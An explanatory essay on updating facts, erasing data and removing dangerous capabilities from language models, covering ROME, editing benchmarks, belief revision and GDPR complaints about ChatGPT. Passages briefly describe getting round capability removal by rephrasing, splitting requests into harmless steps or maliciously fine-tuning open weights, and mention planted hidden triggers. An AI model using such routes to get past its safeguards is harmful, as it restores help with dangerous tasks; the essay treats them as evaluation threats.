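# Success criteria for updating facts, erasing data and removing dangerous capabilities in language models

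## Three reasons to change what a trained model knows

A large language model writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, its training data, and in the process it also learns many facts, some private details and much practical know-how. This knowledge stops changing when training ends, but facts go out of date, people object to the use of their data, and some of the know-how turns out to be dangerous. Developers therefore look for ways to change models they have already trained. Researchers have produced many methods, but it is harder to tell whether a change has worked, because success means something different for each of these reasons.

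A developer may want to change what a trained model knows for three reasons. The first is to update a fact, such as when a city has elected a new mayor and the model still names the old one. The second is to erase data, such as when a former employee learns that the model was trained on her personnel file and several years of her work email, and wants her records removed from it. The third is to remove a dangerous capability, such as when the developer's safety staff discover that the model can help someone make a pathogen. Although all three start with an answer the model should stop giving, they may not be the same engineering problem.

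### Where a model keeps what it knows

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To set them, the developer runs passages from the training data through the model, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. Training a leading model this way takes weeks or months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning continues the same process from the finished weights, using a small set of chosen examples. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes most methods for making a large model forget something as forms of fine-tuning.

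A city clerk who keeps the names of officials in a database can update or remove the mayor's name by changing one row. The next query reflects the change, and every other row stays as it was. A language model has no such row. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes the weights as a compressed representation of the training data. The model does not store the texts, so there seems to be nothing to delete, yet it may be able to recreate parts of them. If the developer deletes the former employee's email from its servers, the weights don't change, and information about her may persist in the model's predictions. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) starts from this problem.

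The difficulty arises because training on each passage about the old mayor shifted many weights by tiny amounts, and passages about football, tax law and cookery shifted the same weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one contained piece of information in a model's weights. The information is also scattered across the training data. Liu's example is the association between Joe Biden and the US presidency, which appears in news articles, books, casual messages and Liu's own blog post. A mayor's name is rarer, but it too will appear in council minutes, local news and photo captions.

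Simpler models do allow something close to deleting a row. If a model consists only of the average salary in an office, whoever keeps the total and the headcount can remove one person by subtracting her salary from the total and one from the headcount. The new average is exactly what it would have been without her. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) generalised this method by rewriting several learning algorithms so that the model depends on its data only through a small number of sums. Forgetting a record then means subtracting its share from each sum. Large language models are not trained this way. Each change to the weights depends on the earlier changes, so a passage that comes early in training affects what the model learns from everything after it, and there is no separate total to subtract the passage from.

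One way to avoid the problem is to keep sensitive or fast-changing material out of the weights and let the model look it up in an external store. Deleting the material then means removing a row from the store. Liu considers this promising but points out that paraphrases and quotations of the same material may remain in the training data. This approach also doesn't help when the weights already contain the material, as they do in all three requests.

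Who holds the weights also matters. A hosted model runs on machines that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can screen inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use and replace the model with a corrected version. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and train them further. The developer cannot recall or repair downloaded copies, and whoever runs one can leave out the filters.

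### Three conditions of success

Correcting the mayor's name is a case of updating, which means changing a trained model so that it holds a new fact in place of an outdated or wrong one. Researchers call the methods knowledge editing. The edited model is judged against the current state of the world. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an edit has a target state specified in advance, whereas unlearning removes information without necessarily putting anything in its place. The model must also give the new name however a user words the question. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, which should also change how the model completes a sentence about where to find "the landmark known as the Eiffel Tower".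 In the mayor's case, the edit must also change answers that depend on who holds the office, such as whose signature belongs on a mayoral order or who counts as the former mayor, but it should not change the answer about where the old mayor was born.

The former employee asks for erasure, which means removing the influence of named training records from a model. Her file and email form the forget set, the data that the model is supposed to lose. The rest of the training data form the retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. The standard of comparison is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so that it never saw her records. The formal definition of erasure requires a model that is indistinguishable from this reference, or nearly so. For many standard kinds of model, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*,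 found no way to remove a person's data completely except retraining from scratch. Liu suggests that a developer could save up such requests and honour them together at the next full retraining, but a person who wants her records removed this month may not be willing to wait.

Under this standard, a correctly erased model may still answer some questions about her correctly, because a model that never saw her records may do so too. If a public conference programme in the retain set lists her name and job title, the retrained reference will probably state her job title correctly, and so may the erased model. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the goal as removing only the additional knowledge that the model gained from the forget set. The model may keep whatever it could have learned or inferred from other sources.

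For the pathogen, the aim is capability removal, which means making a model unable to help with a dangerous task, whatever data taught it. The test compares what someone determined to make a pathogen could achieve with and without the model. Removal has failed if the model takes that person further than a library, a search engine and the other tools within reach would, even if ordinary users rarely see a dangerous answer. To apply this test, the developer needs a threat model, a statement of who might try to recover the knowledge and with what access, data and computing budget. A student with an account on a hosted service is a different threat from a funded group with a downloaded copy of the weights, and removal that stops the student may not stop the group.

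Triantafillou and colleagues propose something close to a retrained reference for unwanted behaviours. They would compare the changed model with one trained without any example of the behaviour, including examples that the developer never put in the forget set. This is a clear target where such a collection of examples exists, but they accept that some general abilities arise from so many different examples that no natural collection exists. Dangerous biology may depend on abilities of that kind. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can remove a particular paper on designing viruses from the training data but cannot in the same way remove a general pattern that the model has put together from many texts. Someone also has to decide where the danger begins, which the training data cannot settle. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a system should block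 only step-by-step instructions for making a bomb or the broadly relevant chemistry too. Even a model that had never processed a sentence about pathogens could, if its weights were public, learn from files that somebody else supplies, which is another reason to judge success by what a person can do with the model.

The standard also has a weakness, because its baseline changes as developers release new models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones, so someone without the model can increasingly use another developer's instead. If every developer measures only against what the others have already released, each can pass while the help that models provide keeps growing.

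### When the old answer disappears

Suppose an engineer tries to meet all three requests by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred examples in which a question about the city's mayor, the former employee or the pathogen gets the reply "I don't know". She then runs a small benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) that counts how often the old answers appear. They never appear, so the model gets a perfect score on all three requests.

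She has shown suppression, meaning that the model has become less likely to state something its weights may still encode. This does little for the city's residents, who wanted the new mayor's name and get none. The model also makes a mistake that the perfect score doesn't reflect. The old name is the right answer when a user asks who ran the city five years ago, so a model that withholds it has become less accurate.

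With the former employee, the score can mislead in both directions. The retrained reference would give her job title because of the conference programme, so a model that refuses has moved away from the standard. Yoon and colleagues warn that blanket refusal can drive a score of overlap with the old answers towards zero while the model departs from the retrained reference. The influence of her email may also survive where no question about her would reveal it. If the model learned to draft replies to customers partly from hers, it may still draft them her way. Yoon and colleagues call such effects derived capabilities and argue that erasure must also remove them, to the extent that the retrained reference lacks them.

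She may instead want the model never to mention her again. Erasing her records does not guarantee this. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may produce a particular phone number even after the developer has removed every record of it from the training data, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. An output filter would serve her better, but it would leave the influence of her records in the weights. She would have to say which of the two she wants, and she may well want both.

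The pathogen benchmark covers only the questions that the engineer thought of, in her wording. Someone with access to the hosted model can rephrase a request or break it into harmless-looking steps. Someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning. An answer that the model still gives may also matter little. If it repeats a paragraph from a first-year biology textbook, nobody gains anything by getting it from the model.

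The engineer's score still has value. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that in many deployments the main risk is exposure, and that a system that reliably withholds the information is then often good enough. One example is a hosted service that must not reveal a home address. But the score only measures the model's outputs on one set of questions, so it doesn't prove that a fact was updated, data was erased or a capability was removed.

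### How "unlearning" came to cover all three

The idea is older than language models. Bogen and colleagues trace it to work more than two decades ago on "decremental learning", which removed data points from one type of classifier. Cao and Yang introduced the name "machine unlearning" in 2015. They wrote about people who want their private data removed and about attackers who slip harmful samples into training data. They also described a member of their laboratory who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for a television quiz show, and the laptop's owner kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search record. In all these cases, someone could identify the data at fault, and the aim was for the system to run as if those data had never existed.

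European privacy law then gave the field its main purpose. The "right to be forgotten" lets people demand that an organisation delete their personal data, which was workable when the data was stored in an orderly structure. Cao and Yang report that Google had removed 171,183 links under it by October 2014. Researchers commonly take the right to cover trained models too, though Bogen and colleagues describe this as still up for debate. Early technical work therefore aimed to produce a model like one retrained without the deleted data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that those methods generally fail at the scale of modern models, partly because many of them need a special training set-up that can't be added after training.

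Language models can also produce almost any text, so people found more to object to in them than in a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Researchers began to use "unlearning" for control over that text. Triantafillou and colleagues list toxic language, knowledge useful for weapons, hidden triggers planted by attackers, the Harry Potter books and the styles of particular artists among the things that papers now propose to unlearn. By 2024, Liu named private data, stale knowledge and dangerous capabilities together as things to edit away. Liu sorts the motives into two groups but puts stale and dangerous knowledge in the same one, "model correction", where developers can supposedly manage without formal guarantees. That seems right for a stale fact such as the mayor's name, but not for dangerous knowledge about the pathogen, because one person who gets past the safeguards may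 be enough to cause harm.

The standard of comparison loosened along with the meaning of "machine unlearning". Qiu and colleagues, who review more than 180 papers, note that retraining a large language model is generally infeasible and that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data. They therefore restate the goal without reference to a retrained model, saying that the model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else. Yoon and colleagues now want to reserve "machine unlearning" for erasure, but papers with any of the three aims still use the term.

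## Replacing an outdated fact: edits and their consequences

Suppose Tom Adair has just replaced Ruth Keller as mayor of Norwick, a fictional city. The model still completes "The mayor of Norwick is" with Keller's name. Some knowledge-editing methods change a single fact like this directly in the model's weights.

### One edit, step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here Norwick, mayor and Ruth Keller. An edit replaces only the object. ROME is a locate-and-edit method, meaning that it changes the weights only where the model seems to recall the fact.

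A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To find where the model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the same sentence through it three times. In the first run, the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicted "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

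They did this for 1,000 statements on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, and the feed-forward modules accounted for most of this effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's name.

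ROME changes one weight matrix, W, in one of these modules, treating it as a lookup table. A vector (a list of numbers) that stands for the subject goes in as the key, and a vector that describes the subject comes out as the value. The Norwick edit takes three steps.

1. Find the key. ROME places 50 short random texts in front of the name "Norwick", runs them through the model, and averages the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. The average is the key, k.
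2. Find the value. ROME searches for a vector, v, that makes the model complete "The mayor of Norwick is" with "Tom Adair" when the module outputs it. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Norwick is a", so that Norwick remains a city. No weights have changed yet.
3. Write the pair into the matrix. ROME replaces W with a new matrix, W′:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

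The term v − Wk is the gap between ROME's target value for Norwick and the value that W currently returns. Dividing by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk scales the correction so that W′k equals v exactly. Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia text to estimate the matrix C, which summarises the keys that the layer normally receives. Including C⁻¹ keeps the total disturbance to those keys as small as possible. For any other key q, the output shifts by Λ multiplied by the single number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so the edit hardly affects a subject whose key makes that number close to zero.

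The correction is rank-one, meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this regular pattern can reveal which layer someone has edited.

The formula does not refer to Ruth Keller or to an election. The edit changes what one module returns for "Norwick" but should barely change what it returns for "Ruth Keller". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the associations run in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. After the Norwick edit, the model may name Adair as mayor when a user asks about the city but still describe Keller as mayor when a user asks about her.

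### The first three scores

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. False statements make a harder test because the model initially gives them a low probability. They used three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, in the wording used for the edit. Paraphrase generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts, such as "Norwick's mayor is". Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

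On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for paraphrases and 75.4% for specificity. The unedited model's specificity was 78.1%, so the edits did little damage to its answers about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% efficacy, but its specificity was only 40.4%. These were good results for Meng and colleagues' purpose, which was to test an idea about where models store facts. They wrote that ROME edits one fact at a time and is not a practical method for large-scale training.

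The three scores are too weak to show whether the developer has updated the fact of who is mayor. Efficacy only compares two probabilities, so Adair can beat Keller even if the model gives a third name a higher probability than either. Paraphrases don't test the answers that depend on who holds the office, such as the one about mayoral orders. Specificity covers other subjects but not other facts about Norwick, such as its population. None of the scores tests what a user would see, because none requires the model to write out an answer and stop.

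### Testing the consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, proposed testing facts related to the edited one. They define a ripple effect as the set of other facts that a model must add, change or drop to reflect the world after the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which the table applies to Norwick.

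| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule change too: the office that Tom Adair holds is mayor of Norwick |
| Compositionality I | "Where was the mayor of Norwick born?" leads to Adair's birthplace |
| Compositionality II | "Who is the mayor of the city where the county museum stands?" leads to Adair, if the museum is in Norwick |
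| Subject aliasing | The city's nickname leads to the same mayor |
| Preservation | If several answers can be true at once, a new one leaves the others in place: adding a councillor does not remove the rest |
| Relation specificity | Norwick's river, county and population stay as they were |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on facts recently added to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 2,000 edits introduce false answers, half for randomly chosen subjects and half for subjects with frequently visited Wikipedia pages. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, its extension MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. They scored only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly.

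Even with those allowances, the methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the models. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting but did poorly on facts that follow by a rule. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 53.8% on such facts for random subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. They also read 200 failures for each combination of method and model they examined, and found the model kept the old answer in at most 32% of them. In the rest, it gave no answer, another wrong answer or unrelated text. So in the Norwick example, a question about the mayor's birthplace might produce neither Keller's birthplace nor Adair's.

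In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on multi-hop questions, which need several facts in a row. In their example, they change the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak and then ask who is married to the British prime minister. One part of MQuAKE has 9,218 cases with invented edits and chains of two to four facts, and the experiments used 3,000 of these cases. The other part has 1,868 cases based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. Each case words the question in three ways, and the model succeeds if it answers at least one of them correctly.

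Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions in the invented set. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. The result was worse for real changes, the kind a mayoral election brings. ROME achieved 100% recall of the new facts, but multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. Accuracy was also 0.3% after MEMIT edits, while MEND did best with 16.0%.

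When Zhong and colleagues prompted the model to write out its reasoning, scores on the real changes rose to 11.3% for ROME and 38.2% for MEND. Once the model has written that the mayor is Adair, it only has to answer an ordinary question about Adair. Without that step, an edited model seems able to give the new name in answer to one kind of question but not to use it in reasoning.

Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates questions where the edited fact comes first in the chain from those where it comes second, and tests repeating an edit in several layers. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is an attempt to deal with ripple effects.

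### Full answers and many edits

MQuAKE and RippleEdits did not challenge the claim that editing at least fixes the answer to the original question. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested that claim. Yang, Sun and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets and used six methods to correct answers that a model had got wrong. Under the usual scoring, success averaged about 96%. When the models had to answer as they would for a user, it averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters.

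Yang and colleagues traced the gap to four practices in earlier tests. Testers used the same prompt for the edit and the test, with no surrounding instructions. They cut the output off at the length of the correct answer and gave credit for partial matches. They also fed the model the correct words as it answered, which is called teacher forcing. If the answer is "Tom Adair" and the model starts with "Ruth", the tester replaces "Ruth" with "Tom" before the model generates the next word, so the model can still get half the answer right.

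Cutting off the output at the right length hid many failures. On Llama-3-8b, with no instructions around the question, ROME scored 95.4% with the cutoff and 47.8% when the model ended its own output. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize and then kept repeating the name. Another said that April Fools' Day ends on April 1st "at noon on April 2nd". The stricter scoring may overstate the failure in some cases, since a reader could still get the right name from the Röntgen answer, but a model that writes like this is unusable.

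Methods also vary widely around the average of 38.5%. On the same model, a constrained form of fine-tuning scored 61.1% and a corrected version of ROME 58.5%, while GRACE, which stores edits in added modules, scored 1.2%. The better methods fix a single fact somewhat more than half the time.

A developer who needs to update one fact, such as the name of a city's mayor, will soon need to update many others. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, ROME's success rate fell to about 0.1% on all three models they tested. Constrained fine-tuning had the highest success rate, averaging 40.5%, but it badly damaged other knowledge. After the edits, Llama-3-8b answered only 0.4% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded.

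Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge editing on a larger scale in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 question-answer pairs built from changes in Wikidata between February and July 2024. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, a method designed for many edits, did not collapse, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level within 10,000 updates.

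Plain fine-tuning with a small set of added weights did better than the specialised methods, even though the field set out to avoid fine-tuning. It also led to gradual forgetting, but blending each new set of weights with the earlier ones kept performance improving across the whole benchmark.

In these tests, no specialised editing method could make a long series of changes and keep the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Both studies used open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME handled ripple effects better in larger models, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. The scoring faults that Yang and colleagues found do not depend on model size.

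### Looking the fact up instead

Perhaps the developer should put the new fact in an external store instead of editing the weights. In this approach, called retrieval, the system searches the store and adds what it finds to the user's question. Even a crude way of supplying the new fact beat ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Cohen and colleagues stated the fact in a sentence starting "Imagine that", which they put before each question.

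Thede and colleagues tested retrieval on all of WikiBigEdit. It was nearly perfect on the updated questions, which were in the store along with their answers. It scored about 79% on reworded questions and at most doubled the time needed to answer. But it barely helped with multi-hop questions. "Where was the mayor of Norwick born?" does not contain Adair's name, so a search is unlikely to find the entry on Adair's birthplace. Their system found both facts it needed in only 10% of cases, and even then the model often failed to combine them.

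MeLLo, a system from Zhong and colleagues, improves accuracy on multi-hop questions by having the model split each question into parts, answer each part, and check each answer against the stored edits. With all 1,868 real changes stored, GPT-3.5 answered 85.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. GPT-J answered 30.7% correctly, against 4.6% for the best weight-editing method on the same model. Because MeLLo gained so much from a stronger model, the case for retrieval has probably improved since 2023. On the invented edits, however, GPT-3.5 answered only 30.9% correctly with the full set stored.

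Retrieval seems to me the better choice today for a hosted service that can search a reliable record of mayors. It still needs testing on the consequences of the changed fact, because an answer can be wrong even when the right entry is in the store. It also leaves Keller in the weights as the current mayor. If the search misses the entry, or someone runs a downloaded copy of the model without the store, the model gives the old answer.

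### What a consistent update requires

These benchmarks depend on someone knowing which facts should change along with the mayor. The theory of belief revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out in 1985, is an attempt to say how a rational agent should change its beliefs. It represents the agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything its members logically imply. If a new sentence p is compatible with K, the agent can add p and whatever K and p together imply, which is called expansion and written K + p. "Tom Adair is the mayor of Norwick" is incompatible with K, because K contains both "Ruth Keller is the mayor of Norwick" and "Norwick has only one mayor".

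The agent then needs revision, written K ∗ p. The revised set must contain p, and it must be consistent unless p contradicts itself. It should also keep as much of K as possible. Contraction, written K ÷ p, has a more modest aim. The agent gives up beliefs until the remaining ones no longer imply p, and puts nothing in its place. The Levi identity, which takes its name from the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion:

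K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". The agent first gives up enough beliefs that it no longer rules out Adair as mayor, and then adds the belief that Adair is the mayor.

The need for consistency explains the ripple effects. Suppose K also contains "Only the mayor signs mayoral orders" and "Keller signs mayoral orders". Once Adair is the mayor, K can't keep both sentences. Keller's birthplace stays because it conflicts with nothing. In contraction, an agent that only wants to stop believing that Keller is the mayor must also give up one of the two sentences about mayoral orders, because together they imply that Keller is the mayor.

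Logic doesn't determine which belief the agent should give up. It could accept that Adair is mayor by deciding that Norwick has two mayors. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, note that philosophers have proposed many standards for this choice without agreeing on one. Some edits also don't determine which new facts should replace the old ones. They point out that if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several plausible places to live and little reason to prefer one. To mark a model's answer to such a question right or wrong, a benchmark's designers would have to choose the new fact themselves.

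### Correcting a mistake and recording a change

In 1991, Katsuno and Mendelzon pointed out that new information can conflict with an old belief either because the belief was always wrong or because the world has changed. They used "revision" for the first case and "update" for the second. In work on language models, "updating" covers both.

The same sentence can lead to different conclusions in the two cases. Suppose a porter knows that exactly one of Norwick's two deputy mayors is in the town hall, but not which. If he sees the first deputy at her desk, he learns about the situation as it already was and can conclude that the second is out. If he instead phones the first deputy and asks her to come in unless she is already there, he will also end up knowing that she is in the building. But he can't conclude that the second is out, because the second may have been the one there before the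 call. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's account, an update changes each situation the agent considers possible as little as the news requires. Revision instead selects, from the situations that fit the news, those closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole.

Whether the old answer was outdated or never true affects how the model should answer questions about the past. If Keller was the mayor until the election, the model should still name her when a user asks who held the office before Adair. It should not name her if she never held the office and the model had confused two people. European data law requires personal data to be kept accurate, which can require a correction of this second kind. Yet ROME receives the same instruction in both cases, which is to produce "Tom Adair" after "The mayor of Norwick is". Hase and colleagues make a related complaint that edits come without a source, a conversation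 or any other context that would help to interpret them.

Updating a model after an election is therefore almost the opposite of erasing data, because the model still needs what it learned from the old council minutes and news reports to answer questions about the past. Those records remain accurate accounts of Keller's term. Retraining the model without them would remove information about Norwick without adding any about Adair. The update should change the date attached to the old fact. An external store can do this with two dated entries, one for each mayor.

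The main benchmarks do little to test whether an edited model answers correctly about times both before and after a change. Invented edits cannot test this, because the changes never happened. Pierre Curie never moved into medicine, for example, so no date for the move would be correct. MQuAKE's real changes could support such a test, but its questions cover only the situation after the change. Thede and colleagues mention two benchmarks for consistency over time, AToKE and ChronoEdit, but describe both as limited in scale and scope.

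### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

All of this assumes that a model has something like beliefs. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing, four of which concern that assumption. A model that learned from millions of authors may produce the views of different speakers depending on the prompt, rather than have one set of beliefs. It would then be unclear whose belief an edit changes. Or the model may be closer to a database that people fill and maintain, with no tendency to keep its contents consistent.

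Even if a model has beliefs and some learned way of revising them, it is not obvious why fine-tuning on a few examples would trigger that process. People revise a belief because they encounter evidence, whereas ROME overwrites part of a matrix. A model can also express doubt either in words or through its next-word probabilities, and Hase and colleagues ask which of the two an edit should change.

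They also ran an experiment in which they could calculate the right answers. They generated sentences from Wikidata facts, with some noise, and trained a small language model on them from scratch. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. This model assigns each claim a probability and updates it by the rules of probability, so it shows exactly how confident an ideal reasoner would be after each edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's, and its answers to related questions did not change as they should have.

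The experiment doesn't settle whether language models have beliefs. A model could have beliefs and revise them badly, or have none and produce inconsistent text. The developer in Norwick doesn't need to know which, because the theory can serve as a specification for the model's answers either way. A tester can check whether the answers about the mayor, the mayoral orders and the previous mayor are consistent with one another.

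### How edits and removals spread

Researchers have also adapted editing methods to delete facts. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares how deletions and replacements spread. It describes both as the same optimisation problem, with three parts: get the target questions right, leave other answers alone, and change the weights as little as possible. For an edit, the target is a new answer. For a deletion, which the paper calls unlearning, the target is a neutral answer, as if "Paris is the capital of" ended in a blank. This resembles the difference between revision and contraction.

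The experiments don't separate the two so clearly. In the removal runs, the retain set contained the rewritten fact, so those runs also taught the model a replacement. Luo and colleagues did not compare the result with a retrained reference. Their "unlearning" is therefore closer to a second method of updating. It is not erasure, and because they worked with ordinary facts, it is not capability removal either.

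They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in a hierarchy. Questions about the DNA double helix, for example, range from what it is, to how it changed molecular biology, to how it affected particular fields such as forensic science. They then applied an editing method, AlphaEdit, and a removal method, ReLearn, at each level, using between one and 10,000 training examples. The thirteen models had between 1 billion and 123 billion parameters, so this test included much larger models than the earlier ones did.

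Edits tended to spread too far, while removals tended not to spread far enough. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o assess open-ended answers and found unwanted changes to related facts in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after removal. Old knowledge that should have gone remained in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after removal. The changed fact contradicted related ones in 30% of cases after editing and 12% after removal. In the Norwick example, an edit that spreads too far might make the model name Adair as mayor of the next town too. A removal that doesn't spread far enough might stop the model from naming Keller as mayor but not from describing her as the person who signs the mayoral orders.

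The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues estimate how often an edit spreads too far from the share of linked questions that the model gets wrong. But a model can also get a linked question wrong because the edit didn't spread far enough, and the ripple-effect studies found many such failures. Many of the reported accuracies are also between 16% and 35%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Luo and colleagues are also inconsistent about where edits spread too far most often, naming the higher levels of the hierarchy in the introduction and the lower levels in the results section.

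One result from Luo and colleagues fits with what Meng and colleagues had said about ROME. Luo and colleagues tested each fact in both directions, as in "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has Paris as its capital". As they added training examples, answers in the direct form changed at first and then levelled off or got worse, while answers in the reverse form stayed much the same. They take this as a sign that the model had kept the older, contradictory knowledge. If so, training the model on thousands more examples of "The mayor of Norwick is Tom Adair" may not stop it from describing Ruth Keller as the mayor.

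## Two complaints about ChatGPT under European data law

The model's answer about Ruth Keller was once true, because she had been the mayor of Norwick. ChatGPT has also made statements about real people that were never true. Two of those people have complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that gives people rights over the data organisations hold about them. The Vienna non-profit noyb, which brings data protection cases, filed both complaints against OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT.

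### A wrong date of birth

noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date when asked for his birthday, instead of replying that it didn't have the information.

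Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, arguing that it couldn't correct the data. It said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would also have hidden everything else about him. Schrems had also asked what data OpenAI held on him and where it came from, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles him to know. According to the German blog datenschutz notizen, OpenAI sent him only his account information and nothing about the training data. noyb asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, to order it to comply with the GDPR, and to fine it.

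An editing method such as ROME could in principle write the correct date into a model's weights. But ROME stops working reliably over a long series of edits, and ChatGPT is so widely used that there could be a great many correction requests.

### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him reproduces the answer. ChatGPT wrote that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. ChatGPT invented the crime, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the gap between two of his own.

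Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb then complained to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025. By then OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the web when asked about a person, and the chatbot no longer told the murder story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may still remain in the system, partly because OpenAI uses conversations for further training by default. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was still reviewing the case and researching ways to reduce such errors.

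noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

It is unclear which training records OpenAI would have to remove, because probably no document in the training data described Holmen as a murderer. A model retrained without every page that mentions him would lose the correct details about his family, but it might still invent a crime when asked about a Norwegian name it had never encountered, so erasure in the technical sense may not solve his problem. The web search helped him more, although it did not change the model's weights.

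### Both cases move to Ireland

When a company operates in several European countries, the GDPR generally gives the lead role to the authority in the country of its main European establishment. OpenAI has an office in Dublin. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by arguing that the Dublin staff mostly worked in sales and that OpenAI made the relevant decisions in the United States. But by June 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority.

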